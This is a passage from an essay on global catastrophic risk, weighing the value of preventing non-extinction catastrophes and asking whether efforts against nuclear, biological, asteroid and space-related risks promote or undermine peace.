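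| Threat | Over 1 billion dead | Extinction | Catastrophes with survivors per extinction (r) | Loss per catastrophe (d) needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 99 | 0.5% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 9 | 5.6% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% | 6.5 | 7.7% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 4 | 12.5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 1 | 50% |

These numbers are opinions from 2008, and subtracting one median from another isn't strictly valid, but the spread is still informative. To reach 50 per cent, a natural pandemic would have to destroy only one part in 200 of the future's value, while a disaster caused by nanotechnology weapons would have to destroy half of it. A single figure for all causes other than AI hides most of this variation.

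A high result can also arise simply because extinction is very unlikely. If each great natural pandemic destroyed 10 per cent of the future's value, preventing such pandemics would be worth nearly ten times as much as preventing extinction by them, mainly because they would almost never kill everyone. The case for working on them would have little to do with extinction.

The assumption that an effort lowers both risks equally is also weak. If a programme against nuclear winter cuts the chance of extinction by 10 per cent but the chance of a catastrophe by only 1 per cent, the benefit from preventing catastrophes falls from 50 to 5 per cent of the benefit from preventing extinction. DiGiovanni, in a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, similarly argues that the projects best at preventing extinction probably aren't the ones best at preventing lesser catastrophes, even if the two often go together.

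### Would the survivors' values be worse?

The loss per catastrophe is the hardest input to estimate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw heavily on Nick Beckstead for it. He wrote GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) to explain why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, worked on both extinction and disasters that would leave survivors.

Beckstead points out that science, income, democracy, religious tolerance and women's rights have made unprecedented advances over the past few centuries, and that scholars disagree about why. One historian he consulted, David Christian, thought a species able to pass a lot of knowledge down the generations was more or less bound to industrialise. Another, Joel Mokyr, thought the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without it nobody would ever have developed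 computers or antibiotics.

Humanity also has almost no experience of a shock on this scale. By the figures Beckstead uses, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars each killed at most 5 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 per cent, but it came before the rapid progress began. He compares humanity to someone who knows little about saplings and has to guess whether one will still grow into a great redwood after losing 40 per cent of its branches.

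He describes several ways the damage could last. Scientists learn much of their craft by working with other scientists, so a disaster that struck the few regions with the strongest research could stop that craft from being passed on. The disaster could also weaken open societies relative to authoritarian ones, until a dictatorship had as much influence as the United States has today. If the decline in violence between states reversed while technology kept improving, a secret weapons programme like the Soviet one could become far more destructive. Less careful scientists working for an authoritarian regime in a violent world might also build the first superhuman AI.

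Beckstead argues that if today's values are much better than those of most societies in history, a society that has to start again will probably end up with worse ones. This could happen even if disasters don't make people cruel. If today's values score 80 on an invented scale and those of a typical past society score 40, a catastrophe with a 10 per cent chance of forcing a fresh start causes an average loss of 4 points, or 5 per cent. With the survey's figures for nuclear war, that loss makes preventing catastrophes worth 45 per cent as much as preventing extinction, which is close to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate.

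Beckstead gave no such percentage. He guessed that civilisation was significantly more likely than not to recover fully, but concluded that, AI aside, the total risk from catastrophes was at least "in the same ballpark" as the risk from extinction events. This doesn't quite confirm the 50 per cent, because his total includes catastrophes that lead to extinction later, for instance when a second disaster strikes during a long stall in science. Brauner and Grosse-Holz exclude those cases, counting them as extinction.

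Paul Christiano, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite in a footnote, thinks that a civilisation that rebuilt itself would recover most of what the catastrophe had put at risk. He expects any society that keeps reflecting on morality to reach very good values eventually, and he is willing to give up moral preferences peculiar to him. If he is right and the loss is only 1 per cent, the figure for nuclear war drops from 45 to 9 per cent.

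This disagreement is partly moral. Descendants of the survivors would presumably rate their own values above ours, and the present looks unusually good partly because people alive now are judging it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a society that enslaves people fails by the standards of the people it enslaves, whatever its rulers think.

Some kinds of society may also last longer than others. Tomasik discusses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that societies that include many people in government innovate better, while exploitative ones grow only as long as they can copy others. If they are right, fairly decent societies would tend to win in the long run, even after a collapse. Tomasik takes some comfort from this, but he still thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy, because military competition forces states to develop technology and nothing comparable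 forces them to become democratic.

A catastrophe might improve the survivors' prospects by serving as a warning, or by delaying dangerous technologies until society was mature enough to handle them. Beckstead replies that people learn narrow lessons from disasters. The 1918 pandemic gave later generations an argument for preparing against disease but didn't make them more careful with nuclear weapons. He also doubts that a catastrophe would delay technology more than it delayed social progress. In a comment on his article, Soeren Mindermann suggested that a disaster caused by poor coordination might teach people to coordinate in general. Beckstead answered that poor coordination had probably played a large part in many devastating wars, which had done little to help the world coordinate on climate change.

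### What past disasters did to the people who lived through them

The Black Death is the closest precedent by death rate, and its effects varied by region. Another commenter, Colin Rust, noted that it is usually thought to have helped survivors in western Europe, where labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom all but disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually solved the same shortage by binding peasants more tightly to the land. The politics that followed depended on who had power when the shock came, so it is hard to assign one value of d to every catastrophe.

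The plague also led to mass murder, because many Europeans blamed the Jews for it. In 2012, the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported that German towns where people had killed Jews during the Black Death were about six times as likely as other towns to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s. The link was weaker in cities with a strong tradition of long-distance trade. Some towns were probably more hostile to Jews before the plague, so the plague may have revealed their prejudice rather than created it. Even so, the study shows that local hatreds can survive nearly six centuries of social and technological change.

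Research on recent wars seems more encouraging at first. In 2016, the economist Michal Bauer and five co-authors reviewed nearly 20 studies, with surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more violence tended to cooperate more afterwards. They joined more local groups, took a larger part in community life and were often more generous in experiments with money. The average effects were modest, but they appeared in many countries and often lasted for years after the fighting.

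However, the reviewers found some evidence that war mainly strengthens cooperation within groups, in which case it need not promote wider peace. In one of the experiments, children in Georgia and adults in Sierra Leone chose how to divide rewards with others. Those whom war had affected more, especially in later childhood and early adulthood, shared more equally with people from their own class or village, but not with people from elsewhere, even though these outsiders were not wartime enemies. In Tajikistan, where the civil war had often set neighbours against one another, another team found that exposure to violence reduced trust within communities as well.

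Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument depends most on cooperation between strangers and between states. A country whose citizens trust one another more and foreigners less may be better at competing in an arms race than at negotiating an end to it. But these studies compare people who suffered more with people in the same country who suffered less, so they can't show how a war changed the country as a whole. The wars were also far smaller than a global catastrophe would be.

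Fear can change people's politics too. In 1997, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner found that Americans who already valued obedience and conformity became more intolerant when they felt society was under threat, while other people did not. Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay, studying attitudes to terrorism after 2001, found instead that strongly authoritarian people supported harsh measures whether or not they felt threatened, and that fear brought everyone else closer to their view. The studies disagree about who changes, but either way a frightened population gives more support to a government that wants to restrict freedom.

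The fear may pass quickly. Just after the attacks of September 2001, 55 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, only 40 per cent thought so, but many of the surveillance powers that Congress had granted since the attacks were still in force. A catastrophe could therefore do lasting harm without permanently changing anyone's values, if frightened people gave a government powers that they couldn't later take back.

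The years after 1945 are the strongest evidence that disaster can improve politics. Governments founded the United Nations to prevent another world war, adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Genocide Convention in 1948, and rewrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949. France and West Germany soon placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, the beginning of what became the European Union. But a terrible war is not enough on its own to improve politics. Similar hopes after the First World War had produced the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the second. The improvement after 1945 also depended heavily on who won, because a victorious Germany would have built very different institutions.

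Even the successful generation failed to stop the race for the most dangerous technology of its time. In 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under the control of an international authority, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. Neither trusted the other enough to go first, so the arms race continued. The war had given both governments vivid reasons to cooperate, but it had also led to the bomb and left them as the two main rivals for power.

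### From catastrophe to a reckless race

Worse politics would do the most lasting harm if it was in place when someone built an AI that could shape the rest of history. Tomasik's essay focuses on this danger, setting extinction aside to ask how a catastrophe would affect cooperation. Countries that cooperate can take time to build an AI that reflects many people's values, including concern for suffering, while those in a race may use whichever AI they can get working first. Tomasik guesses that the future after a race might be worse by 10, 50, 100 or even 1,000 per cent.

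He thinks war is the most likely cause of such a race. The American atomic bomb project, which was meant to win a war, employed over 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India sought the bomb after its conflict with China, Pakistan after its defeat by India in 1971, and Israel because of conflicts with its neighbours. War makes governments spend heavily on technology, accept more risk and distrust foreigners. Nearly any global catastrophe could make war more likely, so even a pandemic might lead to a race.

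This evidence comes from looking for earlier conflicts in countries that built the bomb. Many other countries have fought wars since 1945 without acquiring it, so war may precede most nuclear weapons programmes yet rarely lead to one. Tomasik also assumed that governments would build the decisive AI, or at least control whoever did. So far, companies have led the race, which began without a catastrophe. A catastrophe can make less difference if a reckless race is already likely.

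A catastrophe could also be too destructive to cause a race. The largest AI systems need advanced chips, huge amounts of electricity and international supply chains. A nuclear war that destroyed these would give governments more reason to race but perhaps leave them no way to do so for decades. DiGiovanni is therefore concerned with disasters that damage cooperation without slowing technology much. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity but left factories intact might fit that description better than nuclear winter.

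Tomasik takes the possible benefits of catastrophe seriously. People who have suffered may care more about the suffering of others. A poorer world would develop technology more slowly, which might give people more time to think about its risks. Survivors with less oil and metal might build more democratic states, if the disputed theory that natural resources encourage dictatorship is right. A shared danger can also unite enemies. In a 1954 experiment at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp made peace once they faced problems they could only solve together.

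He doesn't think these benefits are likely to outweigh the harm. Hardship often leaves people with less energy to care about strangers, and slower technology also means slower growth in knowledge and wealth. He grants that disasters sometimes work like a vaccination, and gives the founding of the United Nations as an example, but he thinks wars usually lead to more wars. He adds that nobody should support catastrophes even if they would improve the distant future, because so many people care deeply about preventing them and there would be other ways to improve it that everyone could accept.

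### When a catastrophe also makes the future smaller

Tomasik wrote the essay partly for people who care only about reducing suffering. For them, preventing extinction has a drawback, because it makes a future with suffering more likely. In 2013, he thought preventing catastrophes might reduce suffering enough to make up for this. In a note added in July 2015, he wrote that he was less hopeful and no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI. He thought some threats, such as maliciously engineered diseases, were too likely to kill everyone rather than cause only chaos and conflict. He made an exception for AI because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably still settle space and spread suffering there.

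He changed his mind about r, the number of catastrophes per extinction. In an invented example, a cautious future contains 100 units of suffering and extinction leaves none. A catastrophe creates a 20 per cent chance of a reckless race, which would double the suffering, so the expected total after a catastrophe is 120. The survey's ratio for nuclear war is nine, so an effort that prevents nine catastrophes for each extinction removes 9 × 20 = 180 expected units and adds 100 by preventing the extinction. For engineered pandemics the ratio is four, so the effort removes only 80 units and still adds 100. Preventing nuclear war therefore reduces suffering overall and preventing engineered pandemics increases it, although a catastrophe of either kind adds the same 20 expected units.

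The answer depends heavily on Tomasik's guess about how bad a race would be, and his range is wide enough to support either position. If a race made the future 50 per cent worse instead of twice as bad, the effort against nuclear war would remove only 90 units and would fail too. If a race made the future 1,000 per cent worse, the effort against engineered pandemics would remove 800 units and easily succeed.

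The example also assumes that survivors of a catastrophe would be as likely to settle space as anyone else. DiGiovanni doubts this. He thinks catastrophes would slightly reduce the chance that humanity ever develops the technology that makes the largest amounts of suffering possible. If one catastrophe in ten permanently prevented space settlement, and suffering on Earth alone was negligible in comparison, the expected total after a catastrophe would be 0.9 × 120 = 108 units. Preventing nine catastrophes would then remove only 72 units, and even the effort against nuclear war would increase suffering. The result reverses once the chance of permanently preventing settlement reaches about 7 per cent.

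For someone who welcomes a large future, the same effect is another reason to prevent catastrophes. According to Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, standard economic models imply that a disaster can make the population permanently smaller. If it destroys the same share of people and of everything else used in production, the survivors are no richer or poorer than before and have no economic reason to have more children. A disaster that killed 30 per cent of humanity could then leave the population 30 per cent smaller for good. If the value of the future rose in proportion to its population, d would be 30 per cent even if the survivors' values and politics were unchanged. However, these models describe family size on Earth, and applying them to a civilisation that might one day settle other planets is a stretch.

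DiGiovanni says that a catastrophe would only slightly reduce the chance of settlement, partly because a technological civilisation seems very likely to recover. Overall, he judges that reducing the risk of the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation is potentially promising for people who give special weight to suffering. He reasons, much as Beckstead does, that a society that had to start again would probably drift back towards the worse values that have been normal in history.

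## Do efforts against nuclear, biological and natural extinction risks promote peace?

Preventing a catastrophe prevents its political aftermath. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expected prevention work to promote peace directly, because states that cooperate against a danger, or feel less threatened by it, should get along better. This benefit depends on the method. Two governments might lower the risk of extinction by sharing samples of new viruses. One government might also lower it by studying dangerous viruses in a secret laboratory to protect its own people, but that could easily frighten neighbouring countries.

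### Nuclear limits and hotlines

A state that can't see its rival's arsenal has to guess how large it is. If state A thinks state B will have between 1,000 and 3,000 warheads in ten years, a cautious A prepares for 3,000, and B responds to those preparations. A limit that both sides can check lets them plan for the lower number.

The United States and Russia had such limits, in one form or another, from 1972 until February 2026. New START, the last of the treaties, allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, arguing that Russia couldn't let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies wanted it defeated in Ukraine. Russia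 still promised to respect the limits.

Putin later offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned him down (Daryl Kimball, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, Arms Control Association, 2026), and the Trump administration called for a new agreement that included China. The week the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for quick talks (*Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The two countries also agreed to restore a high-level link between their armed forces. But by December they had not begun negotiations on new limits, either with each other or with China.

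The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. Trump said that when he asked China to stop building weapons, China asked him to cut 2,000 American ones in return.

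In nearly all of these failures, a dispute about something else stopped the arms control. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China dropped its talks with the United States because of American arms for Taiwan. This suggests that arms control results from good relations at least as much as it produces them. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits their declaration with helping to prepare the way for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the declaration in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

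Smaller measures have survived the bad relations. The United States and Russia still use several arrangements from the Cold War, including advance notice of missile launches so that neither side mistakes a test for an attack. Each also runs a round-the-clock centre for urgent messages. On 11 September 2001, the Americans used theirs to assure the Kremlin that their forces were not preparing to attack Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China has few such arrangements with Russia and almost none with the United States, although it voluntarily gave notice of its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

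These measures can prevent an unintended war but do little to prevent a deliberate one. Countries agree to more ambitious limits most easily when the limits don't constrain any of them. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes that China probably wouldn't exceed New START's limit of 700 missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could therefore accept that limit without giving up much, but doing so wouldn't slow its build-up much.

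Efforts to stop more countries from getting the bomb also have a mixed record of promoting peace. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival nuclear programmes and in 1991 set up a joint agency that still inspects both countries' facilities. This is one of the best examples of prevention and peace reinforcing each other, though relations had already improved after both countries' military governments fell. But states have also used force to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme had not yet succeeded.

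### Would fewer nuclear weapons mean more war?

Some strategists think the fear of annihilation has kept the peace since 1945. Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes several of them, including Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, who put the chance of war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "practically nil" because both feared escalation. If they are right, nuclear disarmament, the most obvious way to prevent nuclear extinction, would make war more likely.

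Suppose that nuclear weapons halve the chance of a great-power war this century, from 80 to 40 per cent, but give such a war a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. Abolishing them would cut the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points and raise the chance of a great-power war by 40 percentage points. Someone who cared only about survival would want to abolish them, but someone who thought great-power wars were the main route to terrible futures might want to keep them.

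Mueller thinks nuclear weapons made little difference to peace. He argues that the superpowers had just lived through the Second World War, were fairly content with the result, and had strong reasons to avoid another war like it. He compares nuclear and conventional war to falls from the fiftieth and fifth floors. The higher fall is more frightening, but hardly anyone would jump from either. If he is right, abolishing nuclear weapons would do little to make war more likely.

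Statistical studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war becomes far less likely when both states in a pair have nuclear weapons, and more likely when only one does. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found no significant difference in the likelihood of war between nuclear pairs and others. They contrast this with earlier work implying that nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars.

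Estimates can differ this much because there are so few cases. A dataset covering 1954 to 2010 contains 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states, observed for a total of 1,115 pair-years, and 25 of those pairs had no conflict. If each pair had a 1-in-1,000 chance of war every year, we would expect about one war over the period. There was one, the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. A model can produce an absurdly large effect if it counts no wars, but the effect is hard to detect if it counts one. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyses Bell and Miller's data, allowing more for differences between pairs of states, and does find a robust deterrent effect.

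Even if nuclear deterrence works, abolishing nuclear weapons might not bring back the world of 1938, before they existed, because states would still know how to build them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rearm within weeks, and that any serious crisis could become a race to do so. Deep cuts that leave each side able to retaliate avoid this problem and would reduce the damage if war happened anyway.

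### Safer at the top, more violent below

Reducing the danger of nuclear war might encourage smaller wars. If two rivals are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, each may think it can fight a limited war safely. Glenn Snyder described this effect in 1965, and it became known as the stability-instability paradox.

Suppose two nuclear rivals have a 5 per cent chance of a conventional war in a given decade, and one such war in ten would turn nuclear. Their chance of nuclear war is then 0.5 per cent. Now suppose they remove the weapons most useful for a surprise attack, so that only one war in a hundred would turn nuclear, but they become bolder, and their chance of a conventional war rises to 15 per cent. The chance of nuclear war has fallen by 70 per cent, to 0.15 per cent, while the chance of a conventional war has tripled.

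Rauchhaus's finding that nuclear pairs took more risks in lesser disputes fits the paradox. The argument and new data in Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) point the same way. He finds that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the chance of a conventional war, presumably because starting one is so dangerous. That would weaken the case for arms control as a way to peace, because one of its main aims is to remove that incentive. Bell and Miller, however, found nuclear pairs neither significantly more nor significantly less aggressive at low levels of conflict.

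Most such studies compare nuclear rivals with every other pair of states, including pairs with nothing to fight about. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, built a better comparison for three pairs of rivals. To estimate how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb, they combined the records of other rivals, weighted to give a similar level of conflict before 1990, the year from which they count the two as a nuclear pair. Egypt and Israel made up 57 per cent of the combination, and Greece and Turkey 32 per cent.

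After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above that estimate. Conflict between China and India, a nuclear pair from 1988, stayed close to its estimate. So did conflict between North Korea and the United States after 2006, though that comparison rests on only four years of data. The paradox therefore fits only one of the three cases, the one that led many scholars to believe in it. Even there, the insurgency in Kashmir, whose start Bailo and Goldsmith date to 1987, may explain the rise after 1990 at least as well as nuclear weapons do.

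They draw partly on a 2015 model by Robert Powell, which explains the case of India and Pakistan differently from Snyder. India could defeat Pakistan in a full conventional war, but using all its strength would risk a nuclear one. Pakistan can therefore start small fights that India dare not answer with full force. In this model, the possibility of escalation protects the weaker side, and a more stable nuclear balance might give it less room to provoke its neighbour.

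Scholars disagree about why India held back at Kargil. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief, who said the government wanted world opinion on its side. Sumit Ganguly thinks Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was the main reason. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* also rejects the usual explanation of Pakistan's behavior. The stability-instability paradox is plausible for a few bitter rivals, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that making nuclear war less likely generally makes other wars more likely.

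### Missile defence

Unlike Jervis's window bars, a missile defence can threaten a nuclear rival as much as a weapon does, because it can protect its owner far better if the owner attacks first. In the earlier example of two countries with 1,000 missiles each, a surprise attack leaves the victim with about 100. Suppose that one of them, A, builds a defence that can stop 95 missiles. If B attacks first, 905 missiles get through. If A attacks first, B has only about 100 missiles left to fire back, and about 5 get through.

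B can restore its position by putting another 95 missiles on submarines, where A can't find them. A may then build more interceptors. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, as ways to get past American defences. He may have wanted them for other reasons too, but the defences gave him a good public argument for them.

The same fear has stopped an agreement before. When Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile shield, as Mint recounts. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment. In January 2025, Trump announced a much larger shield, the Golden Dome, which Perry World House lists among the signs that nuclear states are choosing deterrence over cooperation.

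A small missile defence against accidental launches or a country with few missiles could save millions of lives without weakening Russia's ability to retaliate. But Russian and Chinese planners have to consider what a small system could grow into. Limits on interceptors, like those in the 1972 treaty that the United States left in 2002, were a way to assure other countries that a small defence would stay small.

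### Disease surveillance and biological defence

Disease surveillance could ease rivalry by reducing the damage a biological attack would do, which would make an attack less tempting. It could also show where an outbreak began before anyone accuses a rival of starting it.

Smallpox eradication is the best case for cooperation on disease. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated over a billion doses of vaccine, and American scientists and money were central to the campaign's final phase. The last natural case occurred in 1977. The superpowers achieved this during the Cold War, but it did not make them trust each other in other fields. The secret Soviet weapons programme was working on smallpox at the same time.

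An outbreak can also worsen relations between countries, as COVID-19 did. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins in April 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods, officially for unrelated reasons. A government that expects blame has a motive to hide an outbreak, and so may not want better surveillance. Poorer countries also object to sharing virus samples without a fair share of the benefits. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025 left the rules for sharing samples and the resulting vaccines to a later annex.

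The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its scientists intend to do. But the convention has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

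Without inspections, defensive research can look much like offensive research. A scientist who wants to know whether a vaccine works against a new strain of anthrax needs the strain. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said the work was defensive and legal. Americans would have worried if they had discovered the same projects in Russia.

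Even a disarmament programme has drawn suspicion. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure dangerous materials in the former Soviet republics, and it later helped Ukraine make its public health laboratories safer. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it claimed these were weapons laboratories. The UN Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, which only Russia and China supported. Russian leaders may never have believed the accusation, but the secrecy around biological defence made it easier to spread.

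Masks, clean air in buildings and quick tests raise far less suspicion because they work against many diseases and are of little use for making a weapon. A country that secretly vaccinates its soldiers against one rare germ, by contrast, gives its neighbours good reason to wonder whether it plans to use that germ as a weapon. Publishing the research and sharing the vaccine would remove most of the worry, but would also show a real attacker what the defence can't stop.

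### Asteroids

In a 1994 *Nature* article, "Dangers of asteroid deflection", the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that the technology that could push an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto one. They doubted that anyone could prevent misuse reliably enough to justify building such a system before it was needed.

The argument depends on large impacts being rare. If an asteroid big enough to end humanity arrives once in 100 million years, the natural risk is one in a million per century. A system that stopped every such asteroid would still leave people less safe if it created more than a one-in-a-million chance per century of someone misusing it. Astronomers have since found nearly all of the largest asteroids whose orbits bring them near Earth, and none is due to hit in the next century. This makes the natural risk even lower, so a smaller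 chance of misuse would outweigh it.

Far more asteroids miss Earth than hit it. Suppose a system can shift an asteroid's path by ten times Earth's radius. It could then direct at Earth any asteroid due to pass within eleven radii of Earth's centre. A circle of that radius has 121 times the area of Earth's disc, so, ignoring the pull of gravity, the system could turn about 120 harmless asteroids into weapons for each dangerous one it could turn away.

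An asteroid would be nearly useless as a weapon of war, though. It would take years to arrive, people could track it with telescopes, and one large enough to matter would also kill the attackers. Hitting an enemy's territory would also take far more accuracy than deflecting an asteroid from Earth, since a deflected asteroid can miss in any direction. The danger would come from people who wanted to kill everyone or who lived somewhere other than Earth.

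Present technology is also far too weak. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about 33 minutes. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide would be some 240,000 times as heavy. Moving one that size at short notice would probably take nuclear explosives, which gives nuclear states another excuse to keep them. A 2014 American government audit found that officials were keeping some old warhead parts partly because they might be useful against asteroids.

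A more immediate danger is that a deflection only partly works. An asteroid pushed too gently would still hit Earth, but at a different point along a line across its surface, perhaps in another country. If a single government did this to protect itself, the country now at risk might treat it as an attack. Two international groups created on the UN's recommendation now share observations and plan missions, with Chinese, Russian, European and American members. When astronomers briefly gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 a 3 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, the group responsible for warnings issued an alert, and further observations soon ruled the impact out. This cooperation is useful, but it requires little of governments and doesn't involve anything they fight about, so there is little reason to expect it to make them more peaceful.

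### Shelters and recovery plans

A shelter full of food and seeds could save humanity after a nuclear war without making the war less likely. Such measures work only after a disaster, and they don't settle the dispute behind it or change what the survivors believe.

Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk collects reasons to think survivors could rebuild. Stuart Armstrong points out that many technically skilled people would survive a nuclear war, some in submarines, and that people readily form new governments. Robin Hanson thinks that once survivors could share innovations and grow at the pace of early farmers, they would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Both arguments could hold even if the new governments were not peaceful. Tomasik expects military competition to drive part of the recovery, and he left recovery measures out of his case for preventing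 catastrophes.

Shelters could do some harm before a disaster by encouraging rivals to build more weapons. In the 1970s, some American analysts argued that the Soviet civil defence programme would let Soviet leaders fight a nuclear war and expect to survive it. Missile defence raises the same fear, because a country that can protect its people has less to lose from retaliation. Most of the Soviet shelters would have saved few people, but the argument helped make the case for more American weapons.

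The effect on peace depends on whom the measures protect. Plans to feed the world without sunlight would be as useful after a volcanic eruption as after a war, and they don't favour any one country. The seed vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen holds over a million samples from gene banks around the world, and its first withdrawal, in 2015, replaced seeds that researchers could no longer reach because of the war in Syria. A bunker for one government's leaders might instead make them a little more willing to risk everyone else's lives.

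### Settling space as insurance

People living on several planets could survive a disaster on one of them, but settling more planets would also create more powers that might fight. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling the solar system would probably make humanity's position worse. He points out that the space age already made nuclear war more dangerous by producing long-range missiles. Independent colonies could come to see Earth as an enemy and would be able to divert asteroids toward it, which removes the main reason to doubt Sagan and Ostro's warning. Earth's governments might become oppressive to meet the threat. Deudney would keep satellites and scientific missions but give up large settlements for the foreseeable future.

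Torres (2018), in *Space colonization and suffering risks*, extends a similar argument to space settlement. Settlers on distant worlds would evolve, or redesign themselves, into different species with different values. No common government could keep order, because a message to even the nearest star takes over four years. Each civilisation would have highly destructive weapons and no way to be sure of its neighbours' intentions, so each would have reason to strike first. Torres concludes that humanity should delay settling space for as long as possible.

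The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of settlements. Ten settlements form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of war per century, 1,000 settlements would have a war about every two centuries. Any fast spaceship would also be a weapon. A one-tonne object travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as a bomb of about 108 megatons, roughly twice the largest ever tested.

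But the distances that make government difficult also make conquest difficult. At a tenth of the speed of light, an attack from ten light-years away would take 100 years to arrive. If the target saw the launch, it would have 90 years to prepare, scatter its people or fire back. Neighbours that far apart would also have little to steal from each other or quarrel over. A first strike makes sense only if it destroys everything that could retaliate, which is hard when the target is spread across a star system. Torres's argument is therefore weaker than it first appears, although outsiders who could not invade a civilisation also could not stop it from mistreating its own people.

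This reply doesn't answer Deudney, because journeys within the solar system take months or years, and Earth and Mars could plausibly threaten each other and compete for the same asteroids. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019), in a reply to Torres, argues that settling space is still humanity's only long-term option, because some natural disaster will eventually end life on Earth. That is true over hundreds of millions of years, but is no reason to hurry. A colony that depended on supplies from Earth would not survive the loss of Earth, and an independent one is probably many decades away.

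So far, space has produced both rivalry and cooperation. American and Russian crews have shared the International Space Station since 2000. Like the launch notifications, this partnership continued after Russia invaded Ukraine, but it did not prevent the invasion.

### Joint prevention and protection at home

The ratings in the table are judgements about how each effort is likely to affect peace, leaving aside how much it reduces the risk of extinction. The rating for space settlement is the most speculative.

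| Effort | How it could calm rivalry | How it could sharpen rivalry | Likely effect on peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified limits on nuclear weapons | Rivals stop planning for the worst case | Limited wars may seem safer | Modestly good while relations allow it |
| Hotlines and launch notices | Fewer false alarms | Hardly any | Good but narrow |
| Non-proliferation | Rivals inspect each other | Attacks on suspected programmes | Good by consent, bad by force |
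| Missile defence | Less fear of small or accidental attacks | Weakens a rival's ability to retaliate | Probably bad between great powers |
| Shared disease surveillance | Shows early where an outbreak began | Disputes over blame and samples | Slightly good |
| Secret biological defence | Makes an attack less tempting | Looks like a weapons programme | Probably bad |
| Tracking asteroids | Shared scientific work | Hardly any | Close to none |
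| Deflecting asteroids | Joint missions | Misuse, or moving an impact onto others | Depends on who controls it |
| Shelters and recovery plans | Shared reserves of food and seeds | One side seems ready to survive a war | Close to none |
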